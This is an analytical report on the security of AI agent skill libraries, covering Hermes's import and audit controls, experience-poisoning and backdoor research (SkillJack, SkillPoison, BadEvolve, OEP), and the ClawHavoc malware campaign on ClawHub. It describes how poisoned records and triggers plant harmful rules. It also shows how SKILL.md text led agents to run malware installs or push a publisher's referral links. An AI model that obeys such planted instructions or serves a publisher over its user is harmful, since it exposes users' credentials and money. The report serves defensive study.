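Under the current rules, Hermes treats a skill written during a conversation as directed by the user, even if the user never asked for one, as in CodeCut's test. The curator leaves such skills alone until someone hands them over to it, so they can pile up. In the documentation's sample status report, the curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 unmanaged, 78 of them written during conversations.

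### How Hermes admits an imported skill

Hermes can install skills from several registries, including ClawHub and skills.sh, from GitHub repositories, and from any web address that serves a SKILL.md. According to MolTrust, a vendor that examined the code, Hermes downloads the skill into a quarantine folder, scans it, applies a policy, and either installs or blocks it. If it blocks the skill, it deletes the quarantined copy and records the event in an audit log.

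The scan searches the files for text patterns typical of known attacks, such as commands that read stored keys or send secrets to another computer. Its verdict is safe, caution or dangerous. What happens next also depends on the skill's trust level:

- **Builtin** skills ship with Hermes, which always trusts them.
- **Official** skills are optional extras from the Hermes repository, with the same trust.
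- **Trusted** skills come from a short list of outside repositories, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA. Hermes applies a more permissive policy to them than to community skills.
- **Community** skills come from everywhere else. A user who has reviewed one can override a caution with the option `--force`, but not a dangerous verdict.

These levels reflect a skill's source, not its quality. The list of trusted repositories is hardcoded in Hermes, so adding to it requires changing the program. A company's own skill repository therefore starts at the community level, alongside repositories run by strangers.

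After installation, `lock.json` records the skill's source, its content hash, the scanner's version and findings, and the time. Hermes uses this record to detect new versions at the source and local changes to the installed copy. The hash shows whether the files have changed since installation, but proving who wrote them requires a signature.

Hermes's scanner looks for known patterns, so it can miss an attack that doesn't match any of them. It has also had a vulnerability, which GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists for version 2026.4.23 and earlier. Users can add a second scanner from NVIDIA, whose findings appear before they confirm a skill's installation. These findings are only advisory, and Hermes skips the second scan without telling the user if the NVIDIA scanner isn't installed.

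### Skills inside a cloned repository

Skills can also reach the user's machine inside a cloned code repository, without an installation command. Hermes doesn't load these skills automatically. When the user first starts Hermes in such a repository, it shows a notice with the number of skills it found and the command that enables them, `hermes skills trust`.

Once the user trusts the repository, its skills override the user's own skills of the same name in any session there. Scheduled jobs follow the same trust decision, so they load a repository's skills only if the user has trusted it.

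The user's decision covers the whole repository, including skills that its authors add later. Hermes therefore scans each project skill before listing it for the model and scans it again whenever its content changes. If the scan rates a skill as dangerous, Hermes hides it and blocks it from loading. This partly fixes the problem described in the first section, where an approval carried over to files that had since changed. A harmful change that the scanner doesn't recognise would still take effect without a new decision from the user.

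### Two defaults and the reason for them

The two main routes into the library compare as follows.

| | Imported from a registry or web address | Written by the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who usually starts it | The user | The agent, during a task or in the background |
| Security scan | Always, before installation | Only if `skills.guard_agent_created` is on |
| Approval | The user chooses to install the skill | Only if `skills.write_approval` is on |
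| Record of origin | Source and content hash in the lock file | A change-log entry, with the session when available |
| Automatic archiving | Never | Only if `created_by` is `agent` |

Hermes has two independent settings for self-written skills, both off by default. If `guard_agent_created` is on, Hermes scans the agent's changes and asks the user about any that match a dangerous pattern. If `write_approval` is on, Hermes holds every change until the user approves or rejects it.

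Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* says the first default exists because the scanner too often flagged legitimate work that involved the folder for login keys or mentioned the name of an API key. The developers have also argued that the agent can already do the same things through its terminal, so scanning its skills would add friction without much security.

The second argument is partly right. In the default setup, Hermes runs commands directly on the user's machine with the user's access, so a self-written skill mostly contains commands the agent could have run anyway. Hermes also checks commands when the agent runs them, whether or not they came from a skill. Nous Research's *Security* lists the patterns that trigger this check, such as recursive deletion. By default, a second model approves each flagged command, denies it or refers it to the user.

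Unlike a command, which acts once, a skill can affect every later task that uses it. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes from one supplier's invoices that amounts without a currency sign are in dollars. Using that conclusion once spoils one expense report, which the user may read and correct, but saving it as a rule in the expense skill can spoil every later report until someone notices. The check on dangerous commands wouldn't catch this rule, because it contains no command.

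The rule may also take effect when nobody is watching, since a user can have a skill load in full at the start of every session, and a scheduled job can use it overnight. By default, Hermes blocks flagged commands in scheduled jobs because nobody is available to approve them. The job can still run commands that don't match a dangerous pattern, and any kind of command the user has permanently approved.

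Loading a skill can extend the agent's access. Hermes withholds many passwords and keys from the code the agent runs, and a Docker container (an isolated environment for running programs) receives none from the host by default. A skill's header can name the keys the skill needs, and when the model loads the skill, Hermes passes those keys to the agent's code, including code inside the container. Hermes refuses to pass on its own infrastructure keys. Nous Research counts the security scan among the safeguards here, but the scan runs before installation, and self-written skills skip it by default.

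Leaving the scan off is therefore easier to justify than leaving approval off. A pattern scanner wouldn't have caught the dollar rule, but a person reading the one-line change might have. The approval gate keeps pending changes across restarts and can show exactly what each one adds or removes. Messaging apps truncate long changes, so a careful reviewer has to read those in the terminal or dashboard. The gate also takes up the user's time, because the background review may propose changes every ten turns or so. A user who tires of reading them can approve everything at once without checking it.

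Neither setting would contain an agent that an attacker had taken over. Both apply to changes through `skill_manage`, and in the default setup the agent can change the same files with an ordinary shell command. The agent's file tools can also write to the configuration file that holds the settings. An administrator can pin settings so that ordinary users can't override them, but preventing direct changes to the skill files requires file permissions or an isolated environment.

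### What the change log records

Hermes keeps a change log for skills, which it calls the ledger. Each entry covers one change and records:

- the **actor**, which is `agent` for the agent in a conversation, `user` for a person's command, and `curator` for both the curator and the background review;
- the **action**, such as create, patch, delete, archive or rollback;
- the **session** that triggered the change, when available;
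- the path and content hash of each affected file **before and after** the change.

The hashes let the user undo a single edit. Hermes stores the contents of each version under its hash, so a version that appears in many entries is stored only once. When the user rolls back an entry, Hermes restores the files that the edit changed, removes any that it created and leaves the rest of the library unchanged. It can also restore a skill that the agent deleted.

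If Hermes can't write the log entry for an edit, it makes the edit anyway. Nous Research describes the log as "telemetry, never a gate". A full disk could therefore leave an edit with no record and no way to undo it from the log, so an auditor who finds no entry for a skill can't conclude that nobody changed it. Before a rollback, however, Hermes must record the current state, and if it can't, it changes nothing.

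The log records changes made through `skill_manage`, the curator's automatic moves, and the user's commands for archiving, restoring and purging skills. It may miss edits made in a text editor or through the shell, which use none of these. A user can also turn the log off. When the file exceeds 5 MB, Hermes compacts it and then, if necessary, drops the oldest entries, which may include the one for a skill's creation. Setting the limit to zero keeps every entry.

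Even a complete log shows only that the agent added the dollar rule in a certain session, not whether the rule came from the user, an invoice or a web page. Finding the source requires an execution log of what the agent read in that session. The actor field can also mislead. Nous Research states that the curator never changes skills from registries, but the background review can rewrite them, and the log lists `curator` as the actor for those edits too.

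### An imported skill with a second author

Suppose an employee installs an expense skill from a stranger's GitHub repository. Hermes gives it community trust, scans it, finds nothing, and records its source and content hash in the lock file. The skill has a single outside author, and its files match the record.

A few weeks later, the employee corrects a report in which the agent counted a refund as an expense. The background review then adds a line about refunds to the skill's SKILL.md. With the default settings, Hermes neither scans the new line nor asks the employee about it. It records the edit in the change log, with the hashes from before and after.

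The skill's script and most of its text came from the stranger, and the agent wrote one line in response to the employee's correction. The lock file still lists the original source, and its scan findings predate the edit. The agent's change is recorded separately in the change log. Working out who wrote what therefore requires both records, and is possible only if the log entry was written and Hermes hasn't since dropped it.

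Then the original author discovers that the script passes a file name into a shell command without checking it, and publishes a corrected version. The employee runs `hermes skills update`, which compares the installed files with the recorded hash. They no longer match because of a line about refunds in another file, so the command skips the skill and leaves the vulnerable script in place.

This behaviour sensibly stops updates from overwriting people's own improvements without warning. But Hermes also treats an edit by the background review as a local modification, as if the user had made it. The employee may not know that the skill has changed, and so may not realise that updates have stopped. The same thing happens to the skills that come with Hermes if the review edits them.

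Adding `--force` to the update command installs the corrected script but overwrites the agent's line about refunds. Rolling back the agent's edit first should also work, because the restored files will match the recorded hash again. The ordinary update can then run, and someone can add the line about refunds to the new version. Either way, the employee has to know that the edit happened.

With `write_approval` turned on, the employee could have rejected the edit and put the rule about refunds in a separate skill. The imported skill would then have continued to receive updates. However, the agent would have to load both skills for every expense report, and in the previous section's experiments, agents often failed to load the skills they needed. Pinning the skill wouldn't have prevented the edit, because a pin stops Hermes from deleting or archiving a skill but still allows changes to its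 text. Hermes also doesn't accept pins on skills from registries.

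## SkillJack and SkillPoison: how tampered experience becomes a lasting skill

Agents write their own skills from records of earlier work, so an outsider who can influence those records may be able to influence the skills without editing the skill library directly. Security researchers call this experience poisoning.

Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveys 124 papers and finds that systems for growing a skill library differ mainly in which stages of a common cycle they implement. Five steps of that cycle matter here:

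1. The agent finishes a task, and the system saves an experience record with the request, the agent's actions and the result.
2. A model analyses the record to work out what led to success or failure.
3. A model extracts a general procedure and writes it up as a skill.
4. The system stores the skill in the library, separately from the record.
5. On a later task, the agent retrieves the skill and follows it, usually without seeing the record.

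Extracting a skill from past runs has to discard detail, because a procedure full of file names and dates from one run is no use in another. But it can also discard the wording that made a record look suspicious, which SkillJack exploits, or the conditions under which a method worked, which SkillPoison exploits.

### SkillJack: a harmful record becomes an ordinary-looking skill

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can get a poisoned record into the agent's learning material, for example by planting text that the agent will process, contributing to a shared pool of records, or tampering with a dataset. The attacker can't edit the library, change the extraction code or control which skills the agent selects.

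The researchers, who work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, wrote 65 poisoned records of an agent using everyday apps. Each record presented a harmful action, such as sending private data to an outsider or moving money without permission, as a routine part of a legitimate task. They also wrote 65 versions with openly malicious wording and 20 clean records. They fed all 150 records to SkillX and Anything2Skill, two systems that turn experience into skills. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, extracted the skills, chose among them and judged whether they were safe.

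SkillX turned the 65 disguised records into 264 skills. The safety judge had flagged 98.5% of the records but flagged only 11.4% of the skills. This comparison exaggerates the drop in detection, because each record produced about four skills and some of those were harmless. One record about a music collection, for example, produced a skill for listing the songs and another for e-mailing the list to an outside address. A judge that flagged exactly one skill from every record would have flagged 65 of the 264, or 24.6%. The 30 skills actually flagged could have come from as many as 30 different records.

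The skills' names and documentation still helped them avoid detection. In samples of 30 skills, the judge flagged 11 when given only their content, but 3 when also given their names and documentation. A reviewer should therefore read a skill's instructions and scripts before its description.

Anything2Skill was harder to poison. When it received each record as a document, it produced skills from 27 of the 65 disguised records and none of the openly malicious ones. When it received them as conversations, it produced skills from only 7 of the disguised records, because in that mode it learns only from the user's messages, and the harmful actions were in the assistant's. Ying and colleagues don't present this rule as a defence, but it blocked most of the disguised records. It also prevents an agent from learning from its own actions.

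### What remains after the record is deleted

To find out whether deleting the poisoned records would remove the attack, Ying and colleagues ran the same 25 tasks under three conditions.

| Condition | Tasks that triggered the attack |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoned record placed directly in the model's context | 17 (68%) |
| Agent chooses from the skills extracted from the records | 10 (40%) |
| Same, after deletion of the records | 8 (32%) |

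The attack was weaker as a skill than as a record in memory, but deleting the records did little to stop it. The paper reports 80% persistence, which is 8 tasks out of 10, too few for a precise estimate. Some persistence is unsurprising because the system stores skills separately, and deleting a record doesn't change them. The drop from ten tasks to eight may only reflect variation in which skills the model chose.

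None of these tasks caused actual harm. A task counted as triggered if the skill the agent selected failed a safety test combining the judge with a search for known patterns. The researchers also relied on these two detectors to argue that the skills were hard to detect. A skill that escaped both would not have counted as a successful attack, so the paper's figures for stealth and success are partly based on different skills. In a small supplementary check, the model wrote code containing dangerous operations on three of four poisoned tasks and neither of two clean ones. The researchers didn't run the code against live services.

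The success rates in larger tests also depend on unusual libraries, made up mostly or entirely of skills from poisoned records. In the SkillX test, 305 of the 356 skills came from such records, and 18 of 32 attack tasks triggered, as did 3 of 15 unrelated tasks. In the Anything2Skill test, every skill came from a poisoned record, and the success rate was 89.2%. These tests are weak evidence of what would happen in a library where one skill in a hundred is bad.

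### SkillPoison: real successes and a rule that is too broad

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses runs that really succeeded. The attacker chooses which of these runs the system will learn from, up to a fixed number called the attack budget, and can attach notes to them. The attacker can't change the actions, the results or the verdict that a run succeeded.

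The paper calls the situations in which a behaviour is correct its valid contexts. The attack succeeds if the skill retains the behaviour and makes the agent apply it in at least one situation outside those contexts. The procedure is sound, but the condition for using it is too broad.

One example uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables. When a program filters a table, the remaining rows keep their old numbers, which is right for some tasks, but others need the rows renumbered. The attacker selected successful runs in which renumbering was correct, and the system extracted a skill with the instruction to renumber after filtering, grouping or selecting rows in general. On a later task that needed the original numbers, the agent's program ran without an error but returned the wrong table. The agent had solved the same task correctly with a skill formed without the attack.

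To encourage such a rule, the attacker picks runs in which the behaviour affected the result, drawn from several kinds of task. A language model then writes a note for each run, crediting the behaviour with the success.

The researchers tested the attack on AutoSkill, which retrieves skills when they seem relevant, and Trace2Skill, which loads them for every task. The benchmarks were HANS (judging whether one sentence follows from another), PAWS (judging whether two sentences mean the same) and DS1000 (writing pandas code). The researchers counted an attack as successful when the agent got a task right with an unpoisoned skill but wrong with the poisoned one, and its work showed signs of the target behaviour. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-flash and a budget of 15 runs.

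| Benchmark | System | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS | AutoSkill | 94.00% | 24.00% | 73.68% |
| HANS | Trace2Skill | 92.00% | 13.00% | 71.05% |
| PAWS | AutoSkill | 80.00% | 57.62% | 17.86% |
| PAWS | Trace2Skill | 78.57% | 3.81% | 95.71% |
| DS1000 | AutoSkill | 53.57% | 44.05% | 30.56% |
| DS1000 | Trace2Skill | 53.57% | 35.95% | 36.64% |

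The 95.71% success rate in the paper's abstract is the highest of these six results. With GPT-5.5, the rates ranged from 17.24% to 52.30%. On PAWS with Trace2Skill, the rate rose sharply with the budget, from 23.50% with 5 runs to 73.50% with 10 and 95.71% with 15.

Accuracy fell more in these tests than it would for an ordinary user, because the tests concentrate on cases where the rule fails. The HANS test used only sentence pairs for which the learned shortcut gives the wrong answer. On PAWS, an agent that always answered "same meaning" would be right only on the pairs that do mean the same, so a score of 3.81% suggests that almost none of the test pairs did.

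The attacker also has more access than the phrase "successful experiences" implies. In these experiments, the poisoned skill came entirely from runs that the attacker had selected, and the attack needed the notes to work on two of the three benchmarks. Without them, AutoSkill's accuracy rose to 96.00% on HANS and 90.48% on PAWS, higher than with no attack. Removing the notes barely changed accuracy on DS1000. The runs were genuine, but the attacker wrote the notes to argue for the rule. A system that accepts contributors' records but not their commentary would probably block much of this attack.

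Zhang and colleagues also tried SkillJack on the same two systems. It implanted the complete target behaviour in 3 of 18 attempts, and all three successes were with Trace2Skill. SkillJack's results on the two systems it was first tested on therefore don't carry over reliably to others.

### A shortcut from the test server

Suppose a company's agent deploys new versions of a web application. The standard procedure is to back up the database first, which takes twenty minutes. The agent skips the backup on the test server because the data there is disposable. After twelve successful deployments without a backup, it writes a deployment skill that includes the rule "Skip the database backup; it isn't needed."

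The rule is valid only where the company can do without the data. None of the twelve records includes this condition, because it was true every time.

Now suppose the company tests the skill on ten randomly chosen deployments before accepting it. If one deployment in twenty goes to the live server, the test has a 60% chance of including no live-server deployments. Even if it does include one, the skill will probably pass, because the test checks whether the new version is running, and it will be. The missing backup matters only when an update damages the data and the company needs to restore it.

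A check on task success can therefore miss an over-broad rule, either because it includes no tasks outside the rule's valid scope or because the harm does not show up in the result it measures. Voyager's critic, described earlier, checked whether a program had completed its task, and all twelve deployments would have passed that check too.

An attacker can make the fault still harder to find by tying it to a trigger, a feature of a request that activates the rule. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BadEvolve, an attack that adds 20 tasks to those the agent learns from. The agent does the tasks and writes the harmful rule into its own skills, without the attacker editing the skills or the records. Across four skill-writing systems and three benchmarks, with the model Kimi-K2.5, the attacker's chosen behaviour appeared in 79.6% of later tasks that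 contained the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was about 71% when the agent learned without the attacker's tasks, and an average of 1.1 points lower when it learned with them.

Detecting a fall that small would take about 27,000 runs in each group, by the formula in the section on Voyager and SkillsBench. Even then, the test would show only that something had changed, because no ordinary task contains the trigger. However, BadEvolve assumes an attacker who knows how the system learns, has copies of its learning tasks and can add the trigger to later requests.

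### The same failure without an attacker

The company in the deployment example took the sensible precaution of trusting its agent with the test server first. This left it with only runs from the test server, the same runs an attacker with SkillPoison's access would have selected, even though nobody attacked the company.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *OEP* that an agent can draw a bad rule from examples that contain no false statement. They gave a GPT-4o agent correct solutions to unusual maths problems. The solutions used methods that fail on ordinary problems, and the agent drew general rules from them. This attack succeeded in 14.57% of cases. When each solution came with a warning that any other method would end in disaster, the rate rose to 59.14%. The researchers chose the problems to mislead, so 14.57% isn't an estimate of how often the failure happens naturally.

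The attack worked best when all the material consisted of misleading cases, and it had little effect when they were a small share mixed in with ordinary ones. The deployment agent faced the worst case because all its records came from the test server.

The heating-control skill in the MUSE-Autoskill experiment failed in a similar way without an attacker. But over-generalisation doesn't always happen. In SkillPoison's tests without notes, fifteen successful runs that all contained the target behaviour did no damage on HANS or PAWS.

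### Defences that look for harm

Ying and colleagues tested two defences, separately and together. In one, a model reviews each skill after extraction and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The other checks the agent's actions against a list of risky patterns while the agent works.

| System and defence | Tasks that still triggered |
| --- | --- |
| SkillX, review after extraction | 1 of 15 |
| SkillX, monitoring of actions | 0 of 15 |
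| SkillX, both | 2 of 15 |
| Anything2Skill, monitoring with 16 patterns | 17 of 20 |
| Anything2Skill, monitoring with 54 patterns | 4 of 20 |
| Anything2Skill, review and 54 patterns | 1 of 20 |

The review looks surprisingly effective for SkillX, given that it blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned skills. This may be partly because the review removes skills that a model judges unsafe, and the researchers used a similar judgement to help decide whether a task counted as triggered.

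Monitoring stopped all 15 attacks in the SkillX sample, but a sample that small is compatible with a true attack success rate of nearly one in five. The researchers also didn't measure how often the monitor blocks legitimate work. They suggest that the two defences interfered with each other, because removing some skills led the agent to select others whose actions the monitor didn't recognise. That is possible, but a difference between zero and two tasks could easily be due to chance.

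In the Anything2Skill results, the original 16 patterns did almost nothing because they depended on wording, and extraction had rewritten the same actions in more neutral language. The researchers added 38 patterns after studying the failures, so the longer list would probably do worse against an attack it wasn't written for.

Wang and colleagues tested their OEP attack on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A filter for malicious prompts reduced its success rate only from 59.14% to 58.57%. A model that audited the inputs and the saved memories for harm and factual errors reduced it to 40.29%. The same auditor reduced the success rates of four older attacks, which used openly harmful or false material, to below 15%.

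Zhang and colleagues don't report testing any defence against SkillPoison. They say the attack's records pass verification and a search for suspicious words, as one would expect of records of real successes. A search for harmful content wouldn't catch the renumbering rule or the backup rule either, because both are good advice in the right situation.

### Checking where a rule applies

Catching an over-broad rule requires testing it outside the situations that produced it. Wang and colleagues propose that an agent look for more varied test cases before it turns an observation into a general rule. For the deployment skill, this would mean trying the procedure on a copy of the live server, then making an update fail and checking whether the company can recover its data.

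An easier step is to link each skill to the records it was based on. A person who approves changes to the library could then see that all twelve deployments went to the test server and limit the rule to that server. The agent could also list the situations its evidence covers and ask the user before applying the skill anywhere else. Asking takes the user's time, but it is probably worthwhile for a rule that removes a safeguard.

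The same links would help with cleanup. Ying and colleagues recommend them so that deleting or quarantining a record prompts a review of every skill that came from it. Hermes's change log and rollback already provide part of this. The links also have to survive later changes to the library. If the agent merges its deployment skill with another, the merged skill needs the links from both. Otherwise, someone who deletes a bad record won't know that the merged skill still contains a rule that came from it.

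## ClawHub: malware in a public skill registry

In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of harmful skills on ClawHub, the public skill registry for OpenClaw. Publishing a skill in a registry lets an attacker reach many computers without tampering with any agent's experience. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it twice, the second time at the end of January 2026, when it had suddenly become popular.

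Many users connect OpenClaw to their e-mail, calendars and files and let it run commands, so a harmful skill can get the same access. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub nevertheless let anyone publish a skill if their GitHub account was at least one week old.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a prediction market. A few similar skills followed over the next two days. On 31 January the attackers began publishing in bulk, and a single account uploaded hundreds of near-copies, including 28 versions of one automatic updater.

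The next day the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. About a third of these were disguised as cryptocurrency tools. Others were disguised as tools for summarising YouTube videos, tracking share prices or connecting to Google's office software, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's.

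The skills in the campaign worked in nearly the same way. Their documentation looked professional, but a section on prerequisites claimed that the skill needed a separate program, which was malware. Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic macOS Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and login keys. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

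Koi counted the other six skills separately. Three asked users to install a fake authentication tool. Their Mac malware came from the same server as the main campaign's, so Koi could reasonably have counted them as part of that campaign. Two more did search Polymarket, but a command hidden in the working code gave the attacker control of the computer during an ordinary search. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's file of keys to an outside address. The Polymarket and weather skills resemble the file-copying expense script imagined in the first section, because the attack required only that the user use the skill as intended.

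### Why the setup instructions worked

The main campaign used ClickFix, a trick in which attackers use a page or document to persuade people to run a harmful command themselves, usually to fix a supposed problem. Here the supposed problem was a missing component. The campaign didn't exploit a flaw in OpenClaw's code.

People who set up AI tools are used to installing components, because the instructions for many legitimate programs start with other software to install. Antiy CERT argues that this habit makes technically skilled people easier to fool in some ways than beginners. An engineer who would distrust an e-mail attachment is less wary of developer documentation, while a beginner may not manage to open a command window. The documents were also 500 to 700 lines long, and Antiy CERT suspects that the attackers used AI to write them.

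An agent may also comply, because the model may issue installation commands it finds in SKILL.md. Koi describes instructions addressed to the user, whereas Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, describes early skills that directed the agent to run the command. The same text can work on both the user and the model, because both may read the file.

These reports don't measure how often agents complied. The Mac malware still needed a person to enter the computer's password, which it requested through a fake prompt.

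### Why the counts differ

Several organisations counted malicious skills on ClawHub that February, and their totals range from 341 to Antiy CERT's 1,184. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386. BitDegree's *ClawHub Flooded with Malicious Plugins, SlowMist Issues Warning* cites a count of 472 from SlowMist, a blockchain security company.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it covers | Skills examined |
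| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | Malicious skills in an audit of the whole registry | 2,857 |
| 1–3 February | OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Skills from seven accounts | No total given |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Packages from 12 accounts in ClawHub's historical repository | No matching total |
| 9 February | SlowMist | 472 | Entries that its threat-tracking system rated high-risk | No total given |
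| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Malicious skills found as the audit continued | Over 10,700 |

Three accounts explain 773 of the 798 additional packages in Antiy CERT's count of 1,184, compared with OpenSourceMalware's 386. OpenSourceMalware attributed 354 skills to the most active account, and Antiy CERT attributed 677. Antiy CERT also counted 390 packages from a second account and 60 from a third, neither of which appears in OpenSourceMalware's table. Some of the additional packages may have appeared after the earlier count, and others may have been in the historical repository but no longer on the website.

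Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 malicious packages can't be used to calculate the share of the registry that was malicious. It includes many packages that ClawHub had already removed, so dividing it by the 3,498 skills that remained when the report came out gives a misleading figure of a third. Koi's figures can be turned into percentages because each comes with the number of skills examined. The share of malicious skills fell from 11.9% to under 7.7% in two weeks, even though their number more than doubled, because the registry grew faster.

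A count of listings also says little about the number of attackers or methods. The 28 updaters were one attack published 28 times.

### Downloads and victims

The most active account's 354 skills had almost 7,000 downloads when OpenSourceMalware counted them, or about 20 each. Its reach therefore came mostly from the number of skills it listed. Antiy CERT found 60 packages from another account still accessible on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total.

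Neither figure is a count of victims, since one person may have downloaded several near-copies and researchers download malicious skills to study them. In the main campaign, a download led to an infection only if the user or agent also followed the false setup instructions on a computer where the malware could run. If that happened after 1% of the 14,285 downloads, there would have been about 140 infections, and at 10%, about 1,400. Both rates are guesses, and Koi and OpenSourceMalware published no count of infected computers to check them against.

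Removing a skill from the registry doesn't clean a computer that has already run the malware. According to Unit 42, some of the fake updaters set up scheduled jobs that kept the attacker's connection open after the user deleted the skill. Antiy CERT therefore advised users to remove the skills and change the passwords and keys for all accounts connected to OpenClaw.

### The registry's response

ClawHub responded slowly at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that Paul McCarty, the researcher behind the OpenSourceMalware report, contacted the project several times before Steinberger answered that he had too much to do. Within days, Steinberger brought in Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester and early critic of the project, as its security representative. The project removed many of the malicious skills by hand.

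Steinberger also added a button for reporting skills. Each user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub would automatically hide any skill that more than three users had reported. This works for an occasional bad skill but not for hundreds at once. Hiding all 341 skills flagged in Koi's first audit would have taken 1,364 reports from at least 69 users. Four people acting together could also hide a legitimate skill.

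Automatic scanning followed. OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, under which every new skill goes through these steps:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive, together with the publisher's details and the version history, and computes a content hash of the whole.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed the same archive, ClawHub uses that result.
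3. Otherwise it uploads the archive for a new scan. A language model reads the package, starting with SKILL.md, and summarises what the code does.
4. ClawHub approves a skill that the model rates benign, puts a warning on one it rates suspicious, and blocks downloads of one it rates malicious.

The lookup saves work but matches only exact copies. Because the archive includes the publisher's details, the same skill published from a second account has a different hash and needs a new scan. Recognising near-copies like those in ClawHavoc therefore depends mostly on the language model.

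ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily, which can catch malware that VirusTotal didn't recognise the day before. But if a skill fetches instructions or data from another website, the rescan won't detect changes there, because the files in the registry stay the same.

In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and cautioned that harmful instructions in ordinary language won't match a virus signature. Skills flagged as suspicious also remain available, so the warning helps only if someone reads it before installing.

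### What got past the scans

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, while these scans were in use, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the findings on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

Two of the five used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different Mac password stealer. They appeared on 17 May and were presented as assistants for TradingView, a financial charting service. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and returned no verdict on the other. More than 300 skills had used the same structure in February, so these misses are harder to excuse than a failure to spot a new technique.

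A third skill delivered the original Atomic stealer. JFrog, another security company, had disclosed the skill in March, but in mid-May users could still download it and VirusTotal still rated it clean.

The other two made money for their publishers without stealing passwords. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering a financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and then recommend them through referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the installed skill, so a daily rescan of the skill can't detect the change. The other skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, and the operator bought a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any. A malware scanner may find little wrong with either skill, because the harm comes from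 the agent serving the publisher's interests over the user's.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Five is a small number for a registry of this size, but it is only the number one group found, not an estimate of the total.

### Official-looking names

Plugins on ClawHub can have a prefix, called a scope, that indicates which organisation published them. In June 2026, Manifold Security found 23 plugins that used the scopes @openclaw and @clawhub but belonged to unrelated accounts. Unlike the misspellings of ClawHub's name that ClawHavoc had used to catch careless users, this name squatting could also fool careful ones. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub hadn't restricted these scopes to their owners for every package already published.

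The case involved misleading names, not malware, but all 23 plugins could execute code, and several could take powerful actions such as making payments or exporting the agent's configuration. A user who believed OpenClaw's developers had written such a plugin would have had little reason to question those powers, and its real owner could have added harmful code in a later version. According to HEAL Security, Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June, and by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all of them and set up a formal process for naming disputes.

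ClawHub is still open to publishing, but its rules are now much stricter than the one-week test. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* describes scanning, reporting and moderation for public listings. Audits label listings Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. ClawHub and NVIDIA announced a partnership on 1 June, and ClawHub's checks now include an NVIDIA scanner. Users can report suspicious installation instructions, impersonation and names registered in bad faith. OpenClaw can hide a publisher's existing listings or make new ones start hidden until someone has reviewed the problem.

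This system doesn't cover unintentional flaws in skills. OpenClaw doesn't maintain or patch other people's skills, and it tells users to report a vulnerability in a skill's code to the publisher. The flawed scripts described in the first section can therefore stay on ClawHub if their publishers don't fix them.

### How wording affects search and choice

A skill can do harm only after someone finds it and an agent chooses it. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested whether an author can make both more likely by changing only the text of SKILL.md. They took the top 20 ClawHub skills in each of five categories, including e-mail, travel and tax, and ran the tests on their own computers.

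In the search test, up to 20 tokens were added to each file, about 1% of the average file's length. A program chose the tokens to make the file's embedding more similar to that of a search such as "email" or "travel". With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. When ranked against the 20 skills in its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time.

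The 80% top-ten rate overstates the effect of the added text, because half the skills in a list of 20 are always in the top ten. Compared with chance, which is 50% for the top ten and 15% for the top three, the text raised the rates by about 30 and 41 percentage points respectively. When the researchers chose the tokens by searching with a different embedding model, the altered skills reached the top ten about 50% of the time and the top three 14% to 18% of the time, roughly what chance would give. An attacker therefore seems to need scores from the registry's own model, or the internal details of a similar one, to gain much.

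Real registries also take popularity into account. Saha and colleagues modelled ClawHub's ranking as

*S* = *L* + *V* + 0.08 log(1 + *d*),

where *L* measures how well the words match the search, *V* measures similarity of meaning, and *d* is the number of downloads. With natural logarithms, the first 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 skills, add 0.51 to a skill's score. Going from there to 41,665, the highest count among the e-mail skills, adds only another 0.34. A few hundred false downloads would therefore help a new skill more than tens of thousands would help an established one.

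Altered skills with an average download count beat the baseline in 74% of cases under this formula. Altered skills with no downloads beat newly published skills in 94% of comparisons at launch, but in only 40% an hour later, when the newly published skills had begun to get downloads.

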